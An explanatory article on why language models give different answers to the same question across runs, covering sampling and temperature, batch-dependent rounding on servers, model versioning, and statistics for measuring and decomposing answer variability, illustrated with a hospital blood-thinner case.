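# Run-to-run variability in AI model advice and how far to rely on one answer

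## One answer as a draw from many: the basic ideas

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. People ask such models for advice on medicines, contracts, savings, votes and purchases. If someone asks the same model the same question twice, the second answer will usually be worded differently, and sometimes it will recommend something different. This is called run-to-run variability. It matters to anyone deciding how much to rely on a single answer. That includes engineers who use a language model as a *model judge*, to score, rank or classify the work of people or other models, because a model generates verdicts the same way it generates advice.

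*Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* (Landon, Savage and colleagues, 2025) presents four short hospital cases of a kind that doctors are known to handle differently. In one, a 72-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat takes apixaban, a blood thinner that lowers her risk of a stroke. She comes in with bleeding from the upper gut, and her doctors find an ulcer with an actively bleeding vessel at its base and cauterize it. On the second day she feels better, shows no sign of bleeding and wants to go home. Her doctors must decide whether she should restart the blood thinner before she leaves. The ulcer may bleed again if she restarts early, but waiting leaves her without protection against a stroke. In the spring of 2025, the researchers gave this same case to six models, five times each, and some of the models recommended restarting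 in one session and waiting in another.

### From a prompt to a recommendation

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model computes fresh probabilities for the next position. Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, of language models, point to this sampling as the reason why the same prompt, model and settings can produce different outputs. (One of those settings, the *temperature*, makes the choice of the next token more random when it is high and less random when it is low.) The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before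 it:

P(answer | prompt) = P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | prompt, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

So the prompt fixes a probability distribution over an enormous number of possible texts. Most of these texts contain nearly the same advice as others. The probability that the doctor gets a particular recommendation is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that contain it.

In a simplified version of the ulcer case, suppose the answer opens with "Yes" with probability 0.7, "No" with probability 0.1, and "It depends" with probability 0.2. Suppose also that every "Yes" answer recommends restarting, every "No" answer recommends waiting, and the "It depends" answers split evenly between the two. The total probability of "restart" is then 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.8, which leaves 0.2 for "wait".

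A *run* is one complete answer from a model to one prompt in a fresh session. *Resampling* means sending the identical prompt again to get another run. The *answer distribution* is the share of runs in which the model gives each possible recommendation in response to a fixed prompt, here 80% "restart" and 20% "wait". Each run needs a fresh session because if the doctor types "are you sure?" into the same chat, the first answer becomes part of the prompt, and the reply comes from a different distribution. Landon and colleagues cleared the conversation history before every repetition because they wanted to see how much one model varies on one question.

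An ordinary chat window shows only one run. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) attribute this to a design choice: most chat products imitate a conversation between two people, in which a person gives one reply at a time. They suspect that a single, definitive-looking response leads users to assume that the model is highly certain and has one correct answer to each query. In the toy case, one doctor in five would read a well-argued case for waiting and have no way of knowing that four out of five colleagues with the same question had read a well-argued case for restarting.

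### Which differences count

Two runs almost never match word for word, but the differences are mostly harmless. Shyr and colleagues give the example of "The diagnosis is meningitis" and "Diagnosis is meningitis", which a clinician would read as the same statement. The difference that matters for advice is a *flip*, a change in the recommendation itself between two runs or two prompts.

Counting flips requires deciding which recommendation each answer contains. Landon and colleagues assigned every answer exactly one recommendation, whatever its strength, so "I would definitely" and "I would lean toward" counted the same. This rule is sensible for a yes-or-no question, but it ignores how firm the answer was, and a doctor may well act on a firm answer but make a phone call after a hesitant one.

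How much a model's advice varies also depends on how finely its answers are sorted, because someone has to decide which answers count as the same advice. Recommendations to wait four days and to wait two weeks both count as "wait" if the question is whether to restart before discharge, but they contradict each other if the question is when to restart.

### How often a second run contradicts the first

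Once the answer distribution is known, the chance of a flip between two runs follows directly. Both runs recommend "restart" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and both recommend "wait" with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. They agree 68% of the time and contradict each other the other 32%. With any number of options, whose shares are p₁, p₂, … , the rule is

P(two runs disagree) = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

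The chance that two runs disagree is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%, because the dissenting run can come first or second. People tend to expect 20%, since only 20% of runs dissent. For a particular doctor, the chance that the next run contradicts her first answer is 20% if that answer was "restart" and 80% if it was "wait".

With two options, disagreement cannot exceed 50%, which it reaches at an even split. At a split of 95 to 5, it is 9.5%. Sorting the answers into finer categories raises it. For example, if the 20% of "wait" answers divide equally between four days and two weeks, disagreement rises from 32% to 34%.

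All of this concerns identical prompts. Measurement scientists call agreement under identical conditions *repeatability* and agreement when conditions change in a specified way *reproducibility*. Shyr and colleagues take both terms from draft guidance by the US Food and Drug Administration on medical software that contains AI. In their framework, repeatability means the same model, prompt and settings for the same clinical case, and reproducibility means the same model and case under several prompts written in advance. When people seek advice, the condition that naturally changes is the wording. A patient's daughter and a ward doctor will describe the ulcer in different words, and a model could be perfectly repeatable for each of them but still give them opposite recommendations.

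### Noise and bias

A model that gives the same answer on every run can still be wrong every time. The standard approach is to split error into *bias*, the distance between the average answer and the right one, and *noise*, the scatter of answers around their average. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly defines the random error of a measurement as the result minus the mean of infinitely many measurements made under repeatability conditions. Since nobody can take infinitely many measurements, random error can only be estimated.

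The two parts add up in a simple way. In Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls the equation "completely trivial" and extremely important:

mean squared error = bias² + noise variance

It holds because one run's error is the sum of two differences, the average answer minus the right answer and that run's answer minus the average answer. When we square this sum and average over all runs, the cross term drops out because deviations from an average themselves average to zero.

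Suppose the right time to wait before restarting the blood thinner is 7 days, and two models can each give any of four equally likely answers.

| | Answers (days) | Average | Bias² | Noise variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8, 8, 12, 12 | 10 | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Model B | 3, 3, 11, 11 | 7 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

Model B is the worse adviser for a doctor who asks once, although its average answer is exactly right. If she asks many times and averages the answers, model B is better, because averaging removes its variance of 16. Averaging also removes model A's variance of 4 but leaves its squared bias of 9, however many times she asks.

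The same split works for yes-or-no advice if "restart" counts as 1 and "wait" as 0. The 80/20 model has an average answer of 0.8 and a noise variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If restarting is right, the squared bias is 0.04 and the total error is 0.20, which is the share of wrong runs. If waiting is right, the squared bias is 0.64 and the total error is 0.80. The noise variance is 0.16 in both cases, and doubling it gives the earlier figure of 32% for how often two runs contradict each other. That rate is therefore the same whether the model is wrong in a fifth of its runs or in four fifths of them.

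In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from their 2021 book, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe looking at a shooting target from behind. The viewer sees the bullet holes but not the bull's-eye, and so can tell whether the shots are scattered but not whether they are off center. Noise can likewise be measured without knowing the correct answer. The ulcer question was chosen because it has no agreed answer, so the scatter of the responses can be measured but their bias cannot.

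Repeated runs of one model are closer to one expert judging the same case twice, as when a fingerprint examiner sees the same print on another day and reaches a different conclusion, than to the differences that mainly interest Kahneman. Those are between people who ought to be interchangeable, such as two underwriters pricing the same risk. Kahneman also reserves the word noise for *unwanted* variability. Few people would mind if a model suggested a different poem each time, but it is hard to see why chance should decide which of two identical patients goes home on a blood thinner.

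### What it means to rely on advice

Long before language models, engineers and psychologists studied how people use machines that are mostly right. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of that work, separates trust, which is an attitude, from *reliance*, which is behavior. A person can have one without the other, as when a client distrusts a bank adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best option available.

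People can rely on automated systems too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

Lee and See use *calibration* for the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. Measured numerically, calibration compares stated or felt confidence with how often the advice is right, so advice that a person feels 80% sure of should be right in 80% of cases. Lee and See also use *resolution* for how finely trust tracks differences in capability. For example, a model might be right on 95% of questions about doses and 65% of questions about timing. A user who asks equally many of each and feels 80% sure of every answer is well calibrated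 overall, but her trust has no resolution, so she will trust the model too much on timing.

For single decisions, the most careful definitions come from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. They have the person decide first, then see the advice, then decide again. *Over-reliance* is the case in which the person was right, the advice was wrong, and the person switched to it. *Under-reliance* is the case in which the person was wrong, the advice was right, and the person did not switch. Two ratios summarize many such decisions:

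- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person started out wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to it.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person started out right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

A doctor who switches in 6 of 10 cases of the first kind and holds firm in 4 of 5 of the second scores 0.6 and 0.8. Cases where the advice matches the doctor's first decision are excluded, because we can't tell whether the doctor relied on the advice or on their own judgment. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that about half use an older scheme, which counts accepting any wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person would have made the same mistake alone.

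Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, prefer to judge the strategy of relying on an AI, which they call appropriate when the AI can be *expected* to do better than the person. They object to defining *appropriate reliance* as following advice when it is right and setting it aside when it is wrong, because nobody can apply that standard at the time of the decision. In their example, two loan applications are identical in every recorded detail and get the same recommendation from the AI. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so under that definition the same act of reliance is appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other.

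Run-to-run variability strengthens their objection, because now the advice varies as well as the outcome. If restarting is right, a doctor who always follows the 80/20 model counts as relying appropriately in four sessions out of five and over-relying in the fifth, even though the patient, her knowledge and her policy are the same each time. It would be odd to judge her differently in the fifth session. The workable definition of appropriate reliance is therefore following advice when it is right and setting it aside when it is wrong, *as far as the available evidence allows*.

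### One point from an unknown distribution

One answer provides very little evidence about noise. Kahneman's point that noise cannot be found in any particular judgment applies here, since a run from the 20% looks just like a run from the 80%. Schemmer and colleagues similarly distinguish systematic errors, which a person can sometimes learn to recognize, from random ones, which have no pattern to recognize.

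The doctor has to decide how far to trust a distribution after seeing one answer drawn from it. Suppose she knows nothing about the model and treats every possible share p of "restart" answers, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely. She asks once and reads "restart". By Bayes' rule, the probability density of p is now 2p, which leaves a 25% chance that p is below one half and "restart" is the model's minority answer.

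Suppose instead she knows that nine in ten questions of this kind produce a 99/1 split and the rest produce a 60/40 split. The chance that she has read the minority answer is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.4, or about one in twenty. The words on her screen could be identical in the two situations. The difference is what she knows about how the model behaves on such questions, and she can't learn that from the answer itself.

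She could also ask again. If she began with no knowledge and the second run also recommends restarting, the one chance in four falls to one in eight. A third matching run would make it one in sixteen. The patient's ulcer has no effect on these odds, which are only about what the model usually recommends.

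## Where the variation comes from

If the doctor asks again and the answer changes to "wait", the most likely cause is the random choice of tokens, which developers deliberately build in. Turning that randomness off doesn't guarantee identical answers, because the arithmetic on a shared server can vary slightly between requests. The answer can also change because of material the user didn't type, such as web search results, which may differ from one request to the next.

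### Sampling and temperature

A model first computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, write it like this, with T for the temperature, yᵢ for the score of token i and N for the number of tokens:

P(token i) = e^(yᵢ/T) / (e^(y₁/T) + e^(y₂/T) + … + e^(y_N/T))

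With only two candidates, all that matters is the gap between their scores:

P(higher-scoring token) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap/T))

For a gap of 1, the formula gives 88% at temperature 0.5, 73% at 1 and 62% at 2. Halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling the gap. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the highest-scoring token every time.

Suppose that at temperature 1, 70% of runs in the simplified ulcer case open with "Yes", 10% with "No" and 20% with "It depends". At temperature 0.5, these shares become 91%, 2% and 7%, and the share of runs that recommend restarting the blood thinner rises from 80% to 94%. At temperature 2, the share recommending a restart is 66%, down from 80% at temperature 1.

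A low temperature makes the model choose the most likely token more often, but that token may not lead to the most likely recommendation. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model opens with "Yes" in 40% of runs, "It depends" in 35% and "No" in 25%, and that every "It depends" answer ends by recommending waiting. Together, the "It depends" and "No" answers would make 60% of runs recommend waiting. At temperature 0, every run would open with "Yes" and recommend restarting.

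The opening matters so much because the probabilities of all later tokens depend on it. After "Yes", the model is unlikely to argue for waiting. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so their runs can diverge long before any recommendation appears. Suppose half of all runs on the ulcer case start with the risk of bleeding, and 90% of those end by recommending a delay. The other half start with the risk of a stroke, and 90% of those end by recommending a restart. Two runs that start the same way then disagree 18% of the time, while two runs picked at random disagree 50% of the time. In this example, the first step of the reasoning accounts for most of the disagreement.

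Longer answers also give two runs more places to diverge. If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of making two runs differ, the runs would match through a 100-token answer 90% of the time, but through a 1,000-token answer only 37% of the time. Atil and colleagues found that models were less stable where their outputs were longer, both in the option they chose and in the wording. Length may not be the cause, since harder questions can produce longer answers, and in one of their two setups accuracy also fell as length rose. They found this variation even though they ran every test at temperature 0, where the sampling formula allows none.

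### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer

Atil and colleagues gave five models of the time, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, eight sets of multiple-choice questions and repeated each set ten times. They used temperature 0 and a fixed *seed*, the number that starts the random number generator. Accuracy on the same questions still differed by up to 15% between runs. On college mathematics, with worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs for only half of the questions, and it did not produce the same text all ten times for any question. On puzzles about the order of three objects, it chose the same option in all ten runs for 99.6% of questions.

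Their paper also contains an often-repeated figure of 70%. It compares a best possible score, which counts a question as correct if any of the ten runs got it right, with a worst possible score, which counts it only if all ten did. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the figure as a gap between the best and worst observed outcomes, but no two runs were that far apart.

Atil and colleagues could only speculate about the cause, because they did not control the company servers that ran the models. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, written by Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives the fullest explanation, which starts with rounding. Computers store most of the numbers in a model with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total.

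The computation that produces a model's answer doesn't need any operation whose result depends on which core of the graphics chip (GPU) finishes first. Horace He ran the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one chip, and every result was identical to the last bit. This is evidence against the popular theory that additions happen in an unpredictable order because the chip's thousands of cores finish in an unpredictable order.

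What does vary is how many requests the server handles together. To keep its chips busy, a server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the software adds up numbers in a different order depending on the batch size. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with four numbers that belong to one request. If that request is alone, the software splits the sum between two processing units and then combines the halves. If there are four requests, each unit takes whole requests and adds their numbers from left to right. Suppose the numbers are 1230, 4, 4 and 4, and the chip keeps three significant digits:

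- Alone in the batch: (1230 + 4) + (4 + 4). The first half rounds back to 1230, the second half is 8, and their sum of 1238 rounds to 1240.
- In a batch of four: ((1230 + 4) + 4) + 4. Each step gives 1234, which rounds back to 1230, so the total is 1230.

Real chips keep more digits and make much smaller errors, but the principle is the same. A computation is *batch-invariant*, in He's term, if a request gets the same result however many others share its batch. Standard software does not have this property. The server would return the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but the doctor can't see or control who else is asking, so the result looks random to her. The problem is not specific to GPUs, as He points out. Consistent with this explanation, a small Llama model gave identical output every time when Atil and colleagues ran it on their own machines without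 the usual techniques for serving many users quickly.

### From a rounding error to a different word

At temperature 0, a rounding error changes the output only when the two best tokens have almost the same score. At higher temperatures, the effect depends on how close the probabilities are. With two options at temperature 1, a small change d in the score gap moves a probability p by about

p × (1 − p) × d

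The factor p × (1 − p) is 0.25 when the two options are even, 0.16 at an 80/20 split and about 0.01 at 99/1. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports a matching pattern across several chips, models and batch sizes, where rounding had a negligible effect for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and a significant effect for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding therefore matters most on questions where the model's answers would probably vary anyway.

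Horace He's main test shows how a rare difference grows. He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature 0 and had it generate 1,000 tokens each time. The first 102 tokens were the same in every answer. At the 103rd, in the sentence about the physicist's birthplace, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The completed answers included 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. Two answers picked at random would be identical less than 8% of the time.

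The first split is not a change of answer, since Queens is part of New York City. The test counted distinct texts, so it doesn't measure how often rounding would change a recommendation. The multiple-choice results from Atil and colleagues are better evidence that the chosen option can change at temperature 0, although the models tested are now old.

### The fix and its cost

He solved this by rewriting the operations that add up long lists of numbers so that they use the same order for every batch size. With the new code, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

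The fix slows generation. On a smaller model running on one GPU, 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds after one component was improved. He had not put much effort into optimization and considered the slowdown tolerable. Later measurements look worse. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when only one of eleven requests on a server needed a repeatable answer, throughput (the amount of text produced per second) fell by 56% for the whole batch. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74%.

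The paper's own method, CoRun, keeps the fast standard code. It processes each prompt separately, then fills every batch to the same fixed size while generating the answers, so that the order of addition doesn't change. It produced between 15% and 324% more text per second than the batch-invariant code, and it suits busy servers doing bulk work. It was slower than the batch-invariant code when only one request was active and the batch had more than 64 places to fill. Its output is guaranteed to be identical only on the same hardware and software, so moving to a new type of chip could change the answers.

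Developers who run their own models can already turn on a deterministic mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes one that builds on He's work. *LLM-42* suggests that slower inference may be why operators have largely kept such modes for debugging and verification.

Repeatable output doesn't require temperature 0. Zhao and colleagues tested CoRun at temperature 0.6 with a fixed seed, and each of 32 short test prompts produced the same tokens whether it ran alone or in a batch of 32. But a fixed seed only makes the server repeat one random draw. If the ulcer model ran this way, the doctor would get the same recommendation every time she asked. For about one seed in five, that recommendation would be the minority answer, "wait".

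### Changes outside the prompt

Sampling and rounding can make two runs differ even when the model receives exactly the same text, and often the text differs too. When a model searches the web, the pages it finds become part of its input, and the search results may change within hours. The model may also search in one run and answer from its training in another. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* warns developers that at the low effort setting, Fable 5.1 searches less often than its predecessor and answers from memory more often. Whether the model searches could change its advice about a drug with a recent safety warning.

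Chat products can also add saved preferences, notes from earlier conversations or today's date to what the user typed. Two doctors who type the same words may therefore send different prompts. Such differences concern reproducibility, because the conditions have changed, but the person reading the answer cannot easily tell that they have.

The model can also change. A product name doesn't always identify one fixed model. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the name "gpt-5.6" is an alias that sends requests to one of three models in that family. Developers can avoid silent updates by requesting a dated version, but dated versions expire. In September, Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) announced that the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 dated September 29, 2025 would retire on November 30, 2026, fourteen months after that date.

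### Does the time of day matter?

Users have long suspected that models get worse at busy times. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, tested this with a dated snapshot of GPT-4o at temperature 1. From August to October 2025 they sent it the same physics question ten times every three hours, collecting 6,930 answers. The question has four statements about connecting two batteries to two bulbs, and each correct judgment earns a quarter of a point. Scores averaged 0.63, with a standard deviation of 0.26 between single answers, and showed no overall drift across the three months.

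The researchers averaged each group of ten answers and looked for rhythms using Fourier analysis, which breaks a series into regular waves. They found six significant peaks, with periods from about nine hours to about a week. None was at exactly 24 hours, but two were on either side of it, as they would be if a daily rhythm changed in strength over the week. Together, the six peaks accounted for 20.3% of the variance in the averages. Each wave had an amplitude of only about 0.015 points, but when their highs or lows coincided, the gap between the highest and lowest expected scores could reach 0.139 points.

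The evidence for these rhythms is weaker than it sounds. The analysis tested 87 frequencies, each against its own 5% threshold, so about four would pass by chance in a series with no rhythm, not many fewer than the six that did. Sampling also explains nearly all of the movement. Averages of ten answers would have a standard deviation of about 0.082 (0.26 divided by the square root of 10) even if the model never changed. If the 20.3% refers to the six listed peaks, the paper's figures imply an actual standard deviation of about 0.083, which leaves very little for the time of day to explain.

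Tschisgale and Wulff stress that they tested one question on one model and did not establish a cause. They suspect that providers save computing power at busy times, for example by sending requests to compressed versions of a model, and they propose comparing hosted models with local ones that share no load with other users. They also cite two earlier studies that found changes over a month or more. A time-of-day effect is possible, but this study doesn't establish one. An effect of the size they report would matter more to a researcher who collects thousands of answers in one afternoon than to someone who asks once, because single answers vary by much more than that.

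### What users and developers can control

A person using a chat window can keep the wording the same, start a fresh session and, where the product allows it, turn off search and memory. Organizations have a few more options. For example, since October 2026, administrators on Anthropic's platform have been able to turn off the tool that reads web pages or limit it to chosen sites. Neither group can control the batch size on the provider's servers.

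Much advice on getting consistent answers still relies on developers adjusting the temperature setting, but on many recent models the setting is gone or has no effect. OpenAI tells developers to remove it from any request that uses reasoning, and reasoning cannot be turned off on its most capable GPT-6 models. Anthropic returns an error for non-default values on some models. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends the default of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning. The setting has no effect on two later Google models, according to Schmalbach's *Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite Ignore Temperature*, a developer's account of Google's migration guide.

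| Model | What happens to a custom temperature |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Developers must leave it out |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Works only with reasoning turned off |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Causes an error |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Can cause an error |
| Gemini 3 | Google advises against it |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Has no effect |

The last row is the most likely to mislead, because the request still succeeds. A developer who moves an old application to one of these models may believe it runs at temperature 0 when it doesn't.

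Developers can choose an effort setting, which influences how much reasoning the model writes but doesn't fix the amount. On Claude Fable 5.1, reasoning is always on and the model determines its length case by case, so two runs at the same setting can differ in both how long they reason and what they conclude.

Only people who run an open model on their own machines can fully control the variation. They can fix the version, temperature, seed, hardware and the order in which numbers are added, if they accept slower output. Developers who use OpenAI's reasoning models can't see the probabilities of individual tokens, because OpenAI requires them to remove the setting that returns those probabilities, along with the temperature setting. They have to send the prompt many times and count the answers to find out how the model's recommendations are distributed.

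## Measuring and reporting the variation

A developer who has sent the same prompt many times still has to turn a pile of answers into a few numbers, and the choice of numbers affects how consistent the model looks. Suppose a hospital tests a model on four patients who stopped a blood thinner after a bleed. For each patient, the staff ask five times whether to restart before discharge. The recommendations, invented for this example, come out as follows:

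| Patient | Restart | Wait | Modal share | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| B | 4 | 1 | 80% | 60% |
| C | 3 | 2 | 60% | 40% |
| D | 0 | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Average | | | 85% | 75% |

The *modal share* is the share of runs that give the most common recommendation. *Pairwise agreement* is the share of all possible pairs of runs that match. If n runs contain n₁ answers of one kind, n₂ of another and so on, then

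pairwise agreement = (n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1) + …) / (n(n − 1))

For patient B, this is (4 × 3 + 1 × 0) / (5 × 4), or 60%.

The modal share is easier to read, but it overstates consistency when there are few runs. With two options and five runs, it can't fall below 60%, and a model equally likely to give either answer will have an average modal share of 69%. Pairwise agreement for the same model averages 50%, which is the true rate. Neither measure reflects how much the minority answer matters. If four runs recommend the usual dose, the score is the same whether the fifth recommends double the dose or checking with the pharmacist.

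### Agreement beyond chance

If a model recommends restarting for nearly everyone, its runs will usually match even when the patient's details have no effect on the answer. Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for several raters who judge the same cases, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The table contains 12 "restart" and 8 "wait" answers, so chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.48. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

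If all five runs for patient D had recommended restarting, the modal share and pairwise agreement would still average 85% and 75%. But 17 of the 20 answers would now be "restart", so chance agreement would rise to 0.745 and kappa would drop to 0.02. The model would be exactly as repeatable for each patient as before. Kappa would fall because the advice would hardly differ between patients, so nearly all the remaining variation would be noise. Kappa is therefore useful for a set of test cases but not for one patient's question, and it is hard to interpret without the underlying counts.

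Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Alpha for the table is 0.51, slightly above kappa because it includes a correction for small samples. It can be calculated even when some runs are missing. It can also weight disagreements by their size, so that a disagreement between four and five days counts less than one between four and fourteen. The analyst has to choose those weights, and different weights give a different alpha.

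### Entropy and standard deviation

Entropy measures how spread out the answer distribution is. If the recommendations have shares p₁, p₂ and so on,

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

The entropy of the answers is 0 when every run agrees and 1 bit when the runs split evenly between two options. An 80/20 split gives 0.72 bits and an 80/10/10 split gives 0.92 bits, although the most common answer has an 80% share in both. Entropy is therefore useful when a question has many possible answers, such as "which fund should I buy?". It doesn't measure how far apart the options are, and estimates from a handful of runs tend to be too low because rare answers haven't appeared yet.

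For numerical advice, the usual measure is the standard deviation, the typical distance of a run from the average. It can hide a split between two groups of answers. If two runs recommend waiting 4 days and two recommend 14, the average is 9 days with a standard deviation of 5.8, but no run recommended anything near 9 days. A list of the answers would be more useful to the doctor.

Refusals need separate treatment. If a model declines to answer in nine of ten runs, only one number is left, which isn't enough to measure variation. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) marks the standard deviation as undefined when there are fewer than two valid answers, so that refusals aren't mistaken for perfect stability.

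### Four scores for long medical answers

All these measures require someone to sort the answers into recommendations. Shyr and colleagues avoid this by computing four scores directly from the text and the token probabilities. For the two *semantic* scores, an embedding model converts each answer into a vector (a list of numbers), and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align, from −1 to 1. The two *internal* scores use the entropy over the model's 30 most likely tokens at each position, averaged over the answer.

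| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Semantic repeatability | (1 + average cosine similarity between pairs of runs) / 2 |
| Internal repeatability | 1 − average entropy / log₂ 30 |
| Semantic reproducibility | (1 + average cosine similarity between the prompts' average vectors) / 2 |
| Internal reproducibility | 1 − average difference in entropy between prompts / log₂ 30 |

The researchers used 518 questions from the US medical licensing exam and 90 real cases of rare disease. They paired each with five prompts that call for different styles of reasoning, then ran every pairing 100 times on each of three models (ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-4o-mini and the small Llama 3.2-1B) at temperature 0.5. That makes 608 × 5 × 3 × 100 = 912,000 answers.

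None of the four scores counts flips. Two long answers that share most of their text but end in opposite recommendations may have very similar vectors. The rescaling also gives even unrelated texts (a cosine of 0) a score of 0.5. Semantic reproducibility averages the runs for each prompt before comparing prompts, so two prompts that both produce an even split between the same two diagnoses would score as perfectly reproducible. Internal repeatability measures how uncertain the model's next token is, including uncertainty that affects only wording. Internal reproducibility can reach its maximum even when two prompts lead to different diagnoses, as long as this uncertainty is the same under both. Developers can't compute the internal scores for models that don't return token probabilities.

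The smallest model, Llama 3.2-1B, had the highest semantic reproducibility on both sets of cases, which shows why a high score is not a mark of quality. Scores for the rare-disease cases differed less from prompt to prompt than scores for the exam questions. The paper's abstract describes the answers themselves as less variable, but the detailed results support only the narrower finding about scores.

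Shyr and colleagues then tested whether consistency was associated with accuracy. They could do this only for ChatGPT-4's answers to the exam questions, which physicians had graded for an earlier study. Under four of the five prompts, repeatability did not differ significantly between correctly and incorrectly diagnosed cases. Under the fifth, which asked for intuitive reasoning, correctly diagnosed cases had higher internal repeatability. Reproducibility was not significantly associated with accuracy. The scores are only loosely related to whether the diagnosis itself changed, so these results are weak evidence about whether a diagnosis is more likely to be right when repeated runs agree on it.

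### Splitting the variation between question, wording and rerun

A test that covers several questions, with several wordings of each and several runs of each wording, can show where the variation comes from. *Brittlebench* (2026) derives the split from the law of total variance:

total variance = variance between questions + variance between wordings of the same question + variance between runs of the same wording

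For one patient, only the last two parts matter. Suppose the ward doctor's description of the ulcer case leads to "restart" in 95% of runs and the daughter's description does so in 5%. If "restart" counts as 1 and "wait" as 0, the overall average is 0.5 and the total variance is 0.25. Each description's average is 0.45 from the overall average, so wording contributes 0.45² = 0.2025, or 81% of the total. Reruns contribute the other 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. Repeating only one of the descriptions would show only the variation from reruns.

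Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, provide the best measurements of this kind. They gave four models about 400 questions on facts, common misconceptions and school mathematics. They asked each question in seven wordings with the same meaning and ran each wording five times at temperature 0.7. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and question set, rewording a question changed whether the answer was correct more often than rerunning the same wording did. In the exception, the model got only about 1% of questions right, so correctness could hardly vary.

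Qwen-3 8B, one of the models, had disagreement rates on the misconception questions of 17.2% between wordings and 6.6% between reruns. With right answers coded as 1 and wrong answers as 0, the variance is half the disagreement rate, so the variance within a question is about 0.086. Reruns account for 0.033 of this, and wording accounts for the other 0.053, or 62%. These figures leave out changes from one wrong answer to another, so they may understate how often the answer changed.

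The split also shows how to spend a limited number of calls. With V wordings and R runs of each,

variance of the average = wording variance / V + rerun variance / (V × R)

Running a single wording more times shrinks only the last term. With the Qwen figures, ten runs of one wording estimate the model's typical success on a question with a standard error of about 24 percentage points, while running ten wordings once each reduces the error to 9 points.

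Whether wording or rerunning matters more depends on what is measured. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), the prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in how original a model's ideas were, and reruns for 11%. For the number of ideas (fluency), reruns accounted for 34%, and prompts and their interactions with models for at most about 15%. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), wording contributed less than 0.5% of the variance in an average safety rating, while the choice of model judge contributed 43.8%.

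Such percentages also depend on what the researchers varied and how they scored it. Żatuchin (2026), in *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, analyzed 12,933 answers about 20 brands in eight languages. The language of the question accounted for 26.5% of the variance in sentiment, the prompt for 1.1%, and an unexplained remainder for 69.3%. The 15 prompts were different tasks, not rewordings of one task, so the 1.1% doesn't show that wording hardly matters. Nor do the data show that reruns dominate, because the remainder includes interactions (for example, a prompt that works differently in Polish) as well as rerun noise.

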